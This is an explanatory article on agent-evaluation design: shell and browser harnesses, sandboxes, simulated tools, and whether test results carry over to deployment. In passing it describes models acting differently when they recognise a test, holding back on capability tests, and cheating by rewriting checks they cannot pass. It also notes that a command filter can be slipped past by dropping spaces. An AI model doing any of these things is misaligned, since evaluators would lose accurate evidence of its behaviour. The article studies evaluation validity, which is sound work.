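# Shell and browser tools in agent evaluations, and whether test behaviour carries over to deployment

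## How an evaluation gives a model a shell or a browser

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or press a button on a website by itself. To let it do these things, developers add software that reads the model's output, carries out the operations it requests and returns the results. A model that works in this loop, using each result to decide what to do next, is an *agent*. An *agent evaluation* is a test that gives an agent a task on a computer and checks what it did. The test may measure capability (whether the agent finished the job) or conduct (whether it cheated, overstepped its instructions or did damage along the way).

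Many agent evaluations give the model a shell (the program that interprets typed commands on a Linux machine), a web browser, or both. Running `grep`, `cat` or `git` is a *shell primitive*, and opening an address, clicking, typing or scrolling is a *browser primitive*. Evaluators who use a real shell or browser usually assume that the model will behave the same way with it in *deployment*, meaning real work for users. How safe that assumption is depends partly on what sits between the model and the machine, which is more than the phrase "we gave the model a shell" suggests.

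### The loop

A *tool* is an operation that a developer offers the model and that software outside the model carries out. The developer gives each tool a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The software that carries out the operations is the *harness*, which some researchers call a "scaffold". It holds the tool definitions and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction at the start of the conversation. It also controls how much of the history the model sees, enforces permissions and ends the run.

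Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is blunt about the division of labour: "The model never runs anything on its own." One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with the tool definitions.
2. The model replies with a structured block that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A stop signal marks that the model is waiting for a result.
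3. The harness reads the arguments, performs the operation and puts the output, as text or as an image, into a result block.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back, now with the model's call and the result at the end. The model either calls another tool or gives its final answer.

The loop also ends if the model refuses or reaches a length limit. The model receives only the tool's definition and results, never the code that runs the tool. An evaluator can therefore change everything behind a tool without changing what the model receives.

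In a test, step 3 normally takes effect in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a widely used open-source evaluation framework called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it as the model requests them. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a tool's code also stays outside, and only the work that the tool explicitly passes on runs in the sandbox. In deployment there may be no sandbox, and the same commands may act on a user's own laptop.

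*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through the command line, distinguishes several terms that are often used interchangeably. The *terminal* is the layer where text goes in and comes out. The *shell* interprets the commands. A *command-line tool*, such as `grep`, is a program started through the shell. (This sense of "tool" is older than the one above, and the two are often confused.) The *runtime* supplies the files, processes, permissions and resource limits within which a command takes effect. Under these definitions, an agent can do terminal work without a terminal window, as long as it advances the task through commands and their output. A chatbot doesn't do terminal work just because it is started from a command line.

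### One search, four designs

Suppose an agent needs every line that mentions "timeout" in a source folder called `src`, and wants to keep only the first 20. With a tool that accepts any command text, the model's call might carry this:

```
{"command": "grep -rn \"timeout\" src | head -n 20"}
```

Here `grep -rn` searches the folder and everything under it and prints each matching line with its file name and line number. The vertical bar passes that output to `head`, which keeps the first 20 lines. The harness passes the string to the shell, which runs both programs on real files, and the model gets back lines such as `src/client.py:41: timeout = 30`. The model could also have written a command that deletes the folder. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documents a tool of this kind for bash, the most common Linux shell. The developer doesn't write an argument format for this tool, because the format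 comes with the model.

Shell tools differ in what they preserve between commands. Under Anthropic's instructions for the shell tool, the harness keeps a single shell process running, so a variable set in one command is available to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts a separate process for each command; according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a change of folder can carry over but variables do not. Inspect offers both approaches. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* explains that `bash()` opens a new shell for each call, while `bash_session()` keeps one running.

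The second design is a *typed tool*, one with a fixed name and fixed arguments. If each call runs one real command or browser action and returns its real result, it is also a *one-to-one tool*. Inspect's documentation has about the smallest possible example, a `list_files` tool that takes a folder name, runs `ls` on it inside the container and returns the output, or the error message if `ls` fails. For the timeout search, Claude Code has a tool called Grep, and the model would fill in something like this, along with a setting that asks for the matching lines:

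```
{"pattern": "timeout", "path": "src", "head_limit": 20}
```

A real search program, ripgrep, then searches the real folder. The model sees much the same twenty lines as before, though perhaps not exactly. Unlike plain `grep -rn`, the Grep tool skips files that the project has told the version-control system git to ignore. Without that extra setting, it also returns only file names. Experiments would be needed to show how much such differences change what models do. The model can use this tool only for searching.

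A *synthetic tool* has exactly the same definition as the real one, but the code behind it returns output that the evaluator prepared beforehand. The model makes the same call and reads twenty plausible lines, though no program has searched anything and `src` need not exist. Faking the output gets harder when the model next asks to read all of `client.py`, because the evaluator must have prepared that too. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation that runs its agents in a real Linux container, objects to benchmarks that "replace tool execution with predefined responses" on the grounds that agent work is rarely a single call. Handling an email, for example, may involve searching, opening, extracting, drafting and sending.

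Many evaluations use environments that are partly real and partly simulated. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most tools run on mock servers on the evaluators' own machines. The evaluators masked local domain names and file paths so that the servers would look real to the agent, and the agent's own calls determined what information it saw. *AgentCanary* combines a real container with imitation mail and business services.

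In the fourth design, called a *simulated tool*, a second language model writes the result when the agent makes the call. If the agent calls Grep, the second model reads the call and returns twenty invented lines of source code that mention "timeout". If the agent then opens `client.py`, the second model can invent that file too, so nobody has to prepare it in advance. However, only the second model keeps the invented file consistent with the earlier search results, and it may fail to do so.

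Petri, an open-source auditing program that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses simulated tools. An "auditor" model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Anthropic lists both "create synthetic tools" and "simulate tool call result" among the auditor's actions, so Petri's "synthetic" tools are simulated in the sense used here. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which is a joint project of Meridian Labs and UK AISI's red team.

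A Grep call that returns the same text gives the model the same input whether ripgrep, a prepared file or another model produced it. Only further calls could expose the difference. Invented results that look right may still not be good enough to stand in for real ones.

### A click

The browser adds a choice that the shell doesn't have, namely how to say *where*. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* supports two ways. In one, the model first asks to read the page and gets its structure as text, with a label on every element:

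```
link "Getting started" [ref_2]
textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]
```

The model then calls `left_click` with `ref_2` as the target. The harness finds the element in its stored list of labels, clicks it in a real browser, and returns a short acknowledgement, sometimes with a new screenshot. Playwright's *Interaction* describes the same pattern for Playwright, a browser-automation toolkit. A snapshot might label a Submit button `e12`, and the click then uses `e12` as its target.

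The other way is for the harness to send a screenshot and the model to answer with a pixel position. If a banner loads before the click and pushes a link down the page, a click by label can still find the link, but a click by position hits whatever has taken its place. However, labels go stale when the page changes substantially, and some things have no useful label, such as an interface that a program draws as one picture or a video player embedded in the page. Anthropic recommends preferring labels and falling back on positions. Inspect's `computer` tool, which gives the model a whole desktop with Firefox on it, uses screenshots and positions.

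A harness can also simulate either kind of click by returning the text "Clicked element ref_2" with no browser running.

### From special commands to a bare shell

The designers of early coding agents thought a plain shell was a poor fit for a language model. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that models are a new kind of computer user and need their own interface, as human programmers need an editor. They found that the Linux shell had no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file and gave no warning when an edit broke the code. Models also wasted steps on chains of `cd`, `ls` and `cat`, and `grep` sometimes returned too many irrelevant lines.

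So they built special commands on top of the shell. A file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time. An editing command ran a syntax check and discarded any edit that failed it. For the timeout search, the agent would use `search_dir`, which listed the results only if there were 50 or fewer, and otherwise returned a suggestion to use a more specific query. The agent could still use ordinary Linux commands.

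The main test of SWE-agent was SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from Python projects in which the agent must change the code so that the project's tests pass. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks. On a 300-task subset, it solved 18%, while the same model with only a shell solved 11%.

About a year later the same team largely reversed its view. In *Nano SWE Agent*, the SWE-agent page introducing a successor called mini-SWE-agent, the developers write that as models have become more capable, a useful agent no longer needs much of the special tooling. The successor has about 100 lines of Python and no tool except bash, and it runs each command as an independent process. With Gemini 3 Pro it scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-filtered set of 500 tasks. That score isn't directly comparable to the 12.47%, since both the models and the task sets differ,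 but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs a special interface. SWE-bench now has a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs every model with this same minimal agent, so that differences in score come from the models.

Terminal-Bench tests terminal use itself, with tasks that go beyond repairing code. The first release had 80 tasks, including configuring networks, analysing data and building the Linux kernel. Each task had its own container, a human-verified solution and checks on the final state. According to the launch announcement, the terminal was chosen because it is text-based, which suits language models, and because it is powerful, easy to isolate and already used at work by popular agents.

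Its neutral test agent, Terminus, works more like a person at a keyboard than any design above. It sends keystrokes to a single terminal pane, so it can operate full-screen editors, which Anthropic's bash tool cannot. This also gives the agent another way to fail. In the kernel task, Terminus, running GPT-4.1, installed the text editor nano, couldn't use it properly and gave up.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares about a dozen agent benchmarks. It classes WebArena as a test of web navigation in an isolated environment and OSWorld as the extension of such tests to the full desktop. Designs now mix real tools with mock services. Claw-Eval's own benchmark has 300 tasks and a fixed set of 11 built-in tools, including Bash, Grep and a browser screenshot tool. It also has mock email, scheduling and customer-record services, so a single run can include both a real shell command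 and a synthetic email.

### Why evaluators still wrap the primitives

Even if a bare shell is enough for much coding work, evaluators run the model through a harness, partly to record what happens. The full log of a run's messages, calls and results is called the *trajectory*, and a harness can write it where the agent has no access. Anthropic advises developers to log each command before it runs, so that a command that hangs is still recorded. Ye and colleagues collect three separate records: the trajectory, the mock services' own logs of the requests they received, and a snapshot of the files at the end. A plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that their combined grading found, which is a strong argument for checking what an agent did instead of relying on its own account.

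Harnesses limit how long they wait for a command and how much of its output they return, because a command that waits for input will wait forever and a careless search can print more text than a model can take in. Claude Code stops waiting after two minutes by default, and Inspect's examples allow three. Limits on output also differ. Anthropic's sample code for the bash tool keeps the first 100 lines. Claude Code saves anything beyond roughly 30,000 characters to a file and shows the model a short preview. Inspect's built-in sandboxes allow 10 megabytes, beyond which they keep only the end of the output and raise no error. Without `head -n 20`, the timeout search in a large enough project would return different text in each of these three harnesses.

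Safety is the most obvious reason. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether computer-use agents notice danger in long tasks, gives its agents stand-in file and browser tools and no access to live systems. When the tools are real, permissions are easier to write for typed tools. Claude Code lets Grep run inside the project folder without asking the user, because Grep can only read, while a shell command may need approval. In Inspect, an evaluator can require human approval for every mouse click and allow all other actions without it.

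Filtering command text is much weaker. Anthropic's sample filter allows `grep` and `head` but rejects a vertical bar with spaces around it, so it would block the timeout search as written above. The same command passes without those spaces. Anthropic calls the filter a tripwire and isolation the real control, but isolation can be misconfigured. Inspect's default Docker containers have no network access, but a custom configuration file replaces that default, and the container can then reach the internet unless the new file also turns the network off.

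The last concern is repeatability. Inspect gives each test item a fresh sandbox, so one attempt can't leave files behind for the next. UK AISI also warns that the usual name for a container image can point to different software from one month to the next, and recommends fixing the exact version. For the harness, Ye and colleagues avoided commercial products such as Claude Code because these differ in their tools and retry rules, and because they change between releases, so a score from one can't be reproduced after the next update. The drawback is that the harness in the test is not the one that users run.

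## The argument that real tools make test behaviour carry over

The usual reason for giving a test agent a real shell and browser is that results from fake ones are hard to believe. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, fault earlier safety benchmarks for "unrealistic tool abstractions" and give their agents a working Unix shell, file system, Python interpreter and web browser inside a container. *AgentCanary* adds that when tools really run, an evaluator can watch an agent leave a job half finished, recover from an error, or have trouble with something an earlier step left behind.

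All of that is true, and real tools are worth having. But concluding that an agent will behave the same way once deployed as it did in a test with real tools requires several premises that have little to do with tools.

### Five premises

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a method from psychological testing that suits this kind of step. A test score alone supports only a narrow claim about performance on the test's own kind of problem. To claim more, a researcher adds assumptions until the score and the assumptions together imply the claim, looks for evidence on each assumption, and then cuts the claim back wherever the evidence is weak. For agents with real tools, the argument comes out like this:

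1. *Action.* A tool call does in the test what the command or click does in deployment.
2. *Environment.* Whatever answers the call answers as deployed systems would.
3. *Harness.* The rest of the software around the model is the same, or the differences don't matter.
4. *Recognition.* The model does not act differently because it takes the situation for a test.
5. *Use.* The tasks and users resemble those of deployment.

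Therefore, the behaviour that evaluators measured in the test will appear in deployment at a similar rate.

One-to-one tools directly support the action premise. If a call runs `grep` in both testing and deployment, the action can't differ much.

Real tools also support the environment premise, but only inside the container. An agent that runs `git push` in a test uses the real git program, but the server that receives the push may be a stand-in. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't want agents posting harmful material on live websites, so they ran local copies of a file-sharing service, the code-hosting site GitLab and an issue tracker. They also simulated the coworkers and customers the agent could message.

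Using the same tools in testing and deployment does little to make the rest of the harness match, because the system prompt, permissions, stopping rules and amount of history the model sees can all change while `grep` stays the same. A real shell removes one possible clue that the model is being tested, which is invented output that contradicts itself, but the model could still recognise a test from a task that reads like an exam question.

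Real tools have no bearing on the use premise. A real browser will open whatever page the evaluator's task calls for, however odd the task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks by hand and had GPT-4o vary them to make 356, which they then checked. However good these tasks are, running them in a real browser doesn't make them typical of what people ask agents to do.

The premises also matter to different degrees for capability and for conduct. Test recognition is mostly a concern for conduct, because a model that suspects it is being tested can easily see how to look good, although it could also hold back on a capability test. An unfamiliar harness may harm capability more than conduct.

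### One failure, or how often it happens

"Behaviour carries over" can mean that a score, a ranking of models or the rate of a behaviour stays the same, or only that a failure seen in the test can also happen in deployment. These claims need different premises. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, recommends adopting a practice from clinical trials and stating, before estimating anything, the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary figure and how to handle runs that don't go as planned. Agent evaluations often leave some of these unstated.

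The existence of a failure carries over to deployment more easily than any other test finding. Suppose an agent in a test deletes a folder that the user asked it to keep. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) give a good rule for such cases in *The Illusion of Evaluation*: "discovery is not prevalence". One verified deletion shows that the agent can do this, and may be reason enough to fix the problem, but it doesn't show how often the agent will do it.

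The same failure can happen in deployment only if the deployed system shares whatever produced it. The agent must be able to run the delete command without a permission check, and the model must not have deleted the folder only because it treated the folder as fake. The use premise, however, requires only that someone eventually give the agent a similar task, which will happen with enough users.

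A failure that never appears in testing may still occur in deployment. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 independent runs, yet it would occur about 10,000 times in a million deployed tasks. These figures assume the favourable case, in which the test tasks are a random sample of real ones.

Palia and colleagues at Microsoft use the phrase "illusion of evaluation" for the false assurance people get from treating a result as enough evidence for claims beyond what it measured. Their position paper is based on professional experience, not an experiment. They say a claim about frequency requires a defined population, a way of sampling from it, an account of how often the agent has the opportunity to fail, a denominator, and some treatment of cases that aren't independent of each other. Safety evaluators often choose scenarios because those scenarios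 provoke failures, which helps them find problems but not estimate how often those problems occur.

Rates of unsafe behaviour, and how models rank on them, can depend on which tasks are counted. In *OpenAgentSafety*, a judge model found unsafe behaviour in between 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 73% (o3-mini) of the tasks in which the agent got far enough to meet the danger. Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck earlier in about 40% of tasks, so it behaved unsafely in roughly 30% of all tasks. GPT-5 has a lower published rate than DeepSeek-R1 (53% against 63%) but a slightly higher rate over all tasks (about 34% against 32%), because it got stuck less often. Neither measure gives the rate for an ordinary office worker's agent, because the evaluators built the tasks around risks.

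Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a related point about attack success rates, the share of attempts in which an attack gets the harmful result. Such a rate estimates an underlying probability, which has no definite value until someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals to include and what resources the attacker has. Comparing rates based on different specifications is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

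### An invented example

In a made-up example, an agent cheats on 20% of impossible tasks, for instance by rewriting a check that its code cannot pass, and on 1% of ordinary tasks. The evaluators make half of their test tasks impossible, while 2% of tasks in deployment are impossible.

```
Test:        0.50 × 20%  +  0.50 × 1%  =  10.5%
Deployment:  0.02 × 20%  +  0.98 × 1%  =  1.38%
```

The test rate is more than seven times the deployed rate, even though the tools and harness are identical, the model does not detect that it is being tested, and the agent behaves the same way on each kind of task. Only the use premise fails, because the mix of tasks differs between the test and deployment, and that is enough to make the prediction wrong.

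The evaluators have good reason to include many impossible tasks, because cheating is easiest to study on those tasks. With the deployment mix, a test of 200 tasks would include only four impossible ones, and the evaluators would expect less than one case of cheating among them.

The mix also affects which problem looks urgent. About 95% of the cheating in the test happens on impossible tasks, while about 71% of the cheating in deployment happens on ordinary ones. Eliminating all cheating on impossible tasks would cut the test rate from 10.5% to 0.5%, but the deployed rate only from 1.38% to 0.98%.

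This particular failure has a cheap remedy, provided that the evaluators publish the two rates separately. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, gives the general formula, which statisticians call direct standardisation:

```
expected rate = sum over all kinds of task of
                (share of that kind in deployment × rate on that kind)
```

Anyone who knows the deployment mix can calculate the sum, but the test must include every kind of task that deployment includes. If 5% of deployed tasks are of a kind that the evaluators never tried, they have to guess the rate for those tasks. The rate within each kind must also hold steady, which depends on the other four premises. It also requires "impossible" tasks in the test to be impossible in roughly the same way as real ones. An agent might misbehave at very different rates when an evaluator has written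 a contradictory specification and when a request fails because the user forgot to share a password.

Palia and colleagues propose that evaluators write down the narrowest claim their evidence supports and what it leaves open. For the invented agent, they would write that this model, in this harness, cheats on about 20% of the impossible tasks tested and 1% of the ordinary ones, and that the test doesn't show how often real users set impossible tasks. This is more useful than "cheats 10.5% of the time", though less quotable.

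A capability score is the same kind of average, and the number itself carries over only under the same premises. But it is often less sensitive to the mix of tasks, because success rates on different kinds of task may be closer together in relative terms. If an agent solves 60% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives 70%, and a deployment with 2% hard tasks gives 79.6%. That error matters, but it is far smaller than sevenfold. Rare misconduct that occurs mostly in rare situations is about the worst case for carrying a number over.

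### When a ranking survives

A ranking of models can carry over from test to deployment even when none of the scores do. If the deployed harness lowers every model's score by five percentage points, the order stays the same. If it lowers one model's score by ten points and leaves another's unchanged, the order may change. A ranking therefore carries over as long as the differences between test and deployment affect all the models about equally, or at least as long as those effects vary by less than the gaps between the models' scores.

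Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, build this distinction into their statistics. They split the variation in scores into parts: differences between models, differences between harnesses, differences between tasks, and interactions, such as a model doing unusually well in one harness. Their reliability measure is

```
reliability = lasting differences / (lasting differences + noise that can change the order)
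```

where both quantities are variances. An effect that raises or lowers every model equally doesn't enter the noise term, but an interaction between model and harness does. Across 22 benchmarks, fixed pairings of a model with a harness scored between 0.935 and 0.994 out of a possible 1, while the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even the high figures describe how well an order would hold on further tasks like the benchmark's own. They don't show that it would hold for real users.

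The task mix can overturn a ranking too. Add a second invented agent, which cheats on 10% of impossible tasks and 3% of ordinary ones:

| | Half-and-half test | Deployment with 2% impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (20% and 1%) | 10.5% | 1.38% |
| Agent B (10% and 3%) | 6.5% | 3.14% |

A buyer who relied on the test result would choose B and get more than twice as much cheating as with A. The two agents cheat equally often when one task in six is impossible, and A cheats less when the share is lower. If A cheated less than B on both kinds of task, it would cheat less on any mix of them.

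Huang measures this with the "sign-flip radius", which is how far the task mix would have to change before one agent's lead over another disappeared. A small radius means the ranking depends heavily on the evaluators' choice of tasks. The radius is infinite if one agent leads on every kind of task.

Many leaderboard rankings also have little to carry over to deployment, because the test doesn't clearly separate the entries. Huang reweighted the code-repair test SWE-bench Verified so that each of its 12 software projects counted equally. Some scores moved by as much as 12 points, but the conclusion depended on the weighting for only one of the 45 possible pairings of the top ten entries. Of the other pairings, five had a clear winner either way and 39 were too close to call.

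### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether laboratory results apply outside the laboratory, and people who evaluate AI have taken over their vocabulary.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, says that if construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". Palia and colleagues describe a customer-support test that rewards an agent for completing a refund without checking whether the customer controls the account. Bin and colleagues point out that SWE-bench measures code repairs and doesn't directly measure skill with commands. The five premises assume construct validity, without which it hardly matters whether test results carry over to deployment.

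*External validity* is the extent to which a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats it as especially pressing for AI because systems change quickly and study conditions are often far from real use. The conclusion of the five-premise argument is a claim of external validity.

*Ecological validity* usually means the extent to which a test resembles real life. It is the main advantage claimed for real tools, and the vaguest of the three terms. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, complain that psychologists use it to dismiss experiments without explaining what they mean. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something narrower, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it indicates. Later writers confused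 it with Brunswik's idea of *representative design*, in which researchers first say which situations they want to draw conclusions about, then sample tasks and settings from them as they would sample people from a population.

Representative design is the more useful idea here because it distinguishes realistic tools from representative tasks, whereas "realistic" can refer to either. A test can have a realistic shell and a very unrepresentative set of tasks, as the half-and-half test did. Palia and colleagues also reject a simple division of tests into realistic and unrealistic. They would separately assess the workflow, data, users, permissions, incentives, time span and consequences. A real shell might match deployment on permissions and little else, and even its permissions are often broader in a test than a company would grant.

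### Observation, action, transition and reward

Robotics has its own name for a failure to carry over. Engineers often train robots in simulators, and the drop in performance on a physical robot is the *sim-to-real gap*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that language-model agents have the same problem and that researchers are wasting effort by treating it as new. They define the gap as

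```
G = (result in the test) − (result in the real environment)
```

for the same agent and the same measure. To locate its causes they use the *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of acting in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the world changes, and the agent earns some reward. The test can differ from reality in any of these four elements. For an agent searching a folder for the word "timeout", they look like this:

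| Element | In the search task | A possible difference in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The request, the tool descriptions and the lines that come back | The user makes typos or writes in another language |
| Action | The tools on offer and the arguments they accept | Several tools have nearly the same name |
| Transition | What each call changes and returns | The search times out or returns half its output |
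| Reward | What counts as a good result | Time and cost matter as well as the right answer |

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 kinds of disturbance under the same four headings. It found that disturbed observations reduced models' accuracy by less than 5%, while failed tool calls reduced it by about 30%.

The four elements do not correspond neatly to the five premises. One-to-one tools mainly help with action and transition. A harness can affect observation by shortening a tool's output, and action by offering different tools. Recognition falls under observation, because a model identifies a test from what it observes. Reward overlaps with construct validity, since both concern whether the evaluators scored what users care about.

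Liu and colleagues illustrate an observation gap with users who don't write in English. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and the rate for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight Chinese model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in its arguments in Chinese when the software expected English, and a one-to-one tool would carry out the wrong call as written.

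The account handles the task mix less well. In the invented example, G is 9.12 percentage points for agent A, yet a single impossible task gives the agent the same observations, actions, transitions and rewards in the test as in deployment. Liu and colleagues count the user's request as part of the observation, so the mix could go under observations. But that heading would then cover both how people word requests and how often each kind arrives, which need different remedies. An evaluator can add typos and other languages to the test to deal with wording, but needs data on what people ask deployed agents to do to deal with frequency.

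## Whether a wrapped tool is the same action as the command or click

The action premise may not hold even when the same `grep` runs in the test and in deployment, because an agent reaches `grep` only through a *wrapper*, the part of the harness that turns a tool call into a command or a click and turns the outcome back into text. Two wrappers around the same program can start it in different folders, stop it at different times and return different descriptions of how it ended.

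### One build under three wrappers

Suppose an agent has to build a program in a folder called `app`. The build instructions there produce a fast release version if a variable called `MODE` has the value `release`, and a slow debug version otherwise. The agent makes three calls, one for each line:

```
cd app
export MODE=release
make
```

The first line changes the working directory, the second sets the variable and the third runs the build. Anthropic's shell tool keeps the same session open between commands, so the agent gets the release version, as a person typing at a terminal would.

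Docker's *Shell Tool* describes a tool that starts a fresh shell for every call. The folder change made in the first call is lost before the second, and the variable set in the second is lost before the third. The third call then runs `make` in the starting folder, where it stops with an error because there are no build instructions there.

Claude Code falls in between. It loses the variable but keeps the change of folder, provided, according to Anthropic, that the command succeeded and the new folder is inside the project. So `make` runs in the right folder without the variable, builds the slow version and finishes without an error. That is arguably the worst of the three results, because nothing the model reads suggests a problem. If one of Claude Code's helper agents makes the same calls, it loses the change of folder too.

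The model can avoid all this by putting everything in one call:

```
cd app && MODE=release make
```

The `&&` runs the second part only if the first succeeds. This line gives the same build under all three wrappers, so changing the wrapper will hardly affect an agent that habitually joins its commands, but an agent that takes one step per call may start to fail. In a persistent session, `MODE` also stays set after the three separate calls, so a debug build an hour later will come out as a release version.

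### Time limits, output, exit codes and prompts

Now suppose the build takes 40 seconds. Docker's tool stops a command after 30 seconds unless the model has set a longer limit, while Claude Code's two-minute default would let the build finish. Wrappers also differ in what they return after stopping a command. Older sample code from Anthropic returns only a timeout message. *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that, when it can, returns whatever the command had printed before it was stopped. That output can show the model whether the build was nearly done or had stuck on the first file.

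When the output is too long, it matters which part the wrapper cuts. Test programs usually print their summary of failures at the end, so a wrapper that keeps only the first 100 lines can hide the summary from the model. Gupta and colleagues cut the middle and keep both ends.

Every Linux command also ends with an *exit code*, a number that is zero for success and nonzero otherwise. The command `test -f config.yml` checks whether a file exists and reports the result only through its exit code, printing nothing. Anthropic's older sample returns the printed output and error text but not the exit code, so the model would get an empty result whether or not the file existed.

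Passing the exit code on creates a different problem, because many non-zero codes don't mean that a tool malfunctioned. `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, and a test program returns a non-zero code when it works correctly and finds a bug. Gupta and colleagues had a judge model sort the calls their harness had counted as errors, and found substantially fewer real malfunctions than the raw count. Comparing agents by their number of failed calls therefore depends on what the wrapper counts as a failure.

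A typed search tool is easier to use than the command it runs in one respect, which is that the model doesn't have to handle shell quotation marks. A model that wants to find the word "don't" might write `grep 'don't' notes.txt`. The shell treats the apostrophe in "don't" as the end of the quotation and the final mark as the start of another, which never closes, so the command fails. With the typed tool, the model puts `don't` in the pattern field, and a well-written wrapper passes it to the command correctly. A test with typed tools may therefore overstate how well an agent will perform with a plain shell in deployment.

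Some programs pause for input. `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, may prompt for a password. In Docker's default setup the command then hangs until it times out, and the agent usually gives up and prints instructions for the user. The owner can switch on a password prompt, but the software declines it automatically when nobody is at the screen. An unattended test might therefore show that an agent can't install a system package, even though it would succeed with a user there to type the password. The test would also miss anything careless the agent would then do with administrator rights.

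The shell itself may be a different program. On a Windows laptop with PowerShell 5.1, `&&` is a syntax error, and `grep` and `head` don't exist. Docker's tool identifies the shell to the model and adds a hint after typical mistakes. Still, a good score in Linux containers is little evidence that an agent can use PowerShell well.

### Joined commands

A plain shell also lets a model combine programs. To find the five files that mention "timeout" on the most lines, it could write:

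```
grep -rc "timeout" src | sort -t: -k2 -nr | head -n 5
```

In a shell pipeline, `grep` can count the matching lines in each file, `sort` can put the largest counts first and `head` can keep the top five. A typed search tool could run the same search and return the same counts, but the model would then have to read the whole list and pick out the top five itself, and it can make mistakes that `sort` doesn't.

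Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran the fullest comparison of a shell with typed tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks through five interfaces:

- typed tools only
- bash and typed tools
- bash only
- bash and a permanent folder where the agent could save scripts for later tasks
- *programmatic tool calling*, in which the model writes short Python programs that can loop over the typed tools but cannot reach a shell

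The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany (174 tasks) simulates a software company with chat, file sharing, code hosting and project tracking, and GPT-5 plays the coworkers. APEX-Agents (480 tasks) consists of document-heavy work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Both give partial credit. The scores below are percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
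|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9 (38.7–51.0) | 45.3 (39.3–51.3) | 41.1 (37.4–44.8) | 39.8 (36.1–43.4) |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2 (61.3–73.0) | 66.3 (60.3–72.2) | 47.2 (43.5–50.8) | 45.5 (41.8–49.3) |
| Bash only | 69.4 (63.7–74.9) | 67.1 (61.4–72.7) | 48.5 (44.9–52.2) | 44.6 (40.8–48.3) |
| Bash and saved scripts | 67.1 (61.2–72.7) | 66.4 (61.0–71.8) | 46.9 (43.3–50.7) | 45.9 (42.2–49.7) |
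| Programs over typed tools | 52.9 (46.8–59.1) | 45.1 (39.2–51.2) | 40.1 (36.5–43.7) | 37.8 (34.2–41.5) |

Averaged over the two models, bash alone beat typed tools by 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany (interval 20.6 to 29.0) and by 6.2 points on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). It also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. Adding the typed tools to bash did not detectably change the score. The interface mattered most in software engineering and least in corporate law, where all five interfaces had similar scores.

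Of the models' bash-only calls, 94.3% on TheAgentCompany and 96.5% on APEX-Agents were "composed", meaning they contained a pipe, a loop, several lines or a similar construction. The median call on TheAgentCompany contained four commands. If an evaluator replaced the shell with one typed tool per command, the agent would have to split most of these calls into several.

Permission rules can have a similar effect. Docker's agent has a mode for unattended use that runs only commands on a safe list, and it never counts joined commands as safe. It would allow `git status` but refuse `git status | head`. More than half of the bash-only calls on TheAgentCompany contained a pipe, so this mode would refuse many calls from an agent with the same habits unless the owner had written rules to permit them.

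The limited choice of functions in the other interfaces probably contributed more to bash's lead than its ability to join commands. Programmatic tool calling can join operations too, yet on TheAgentCompany it scored 21.2 points below bash and only 3.5 above ordinary typed calls. Unfamiliarity with programmatic calling may also have lowered its score, since only 65% of the program calls ran successfully, against 92% of the bash calls.

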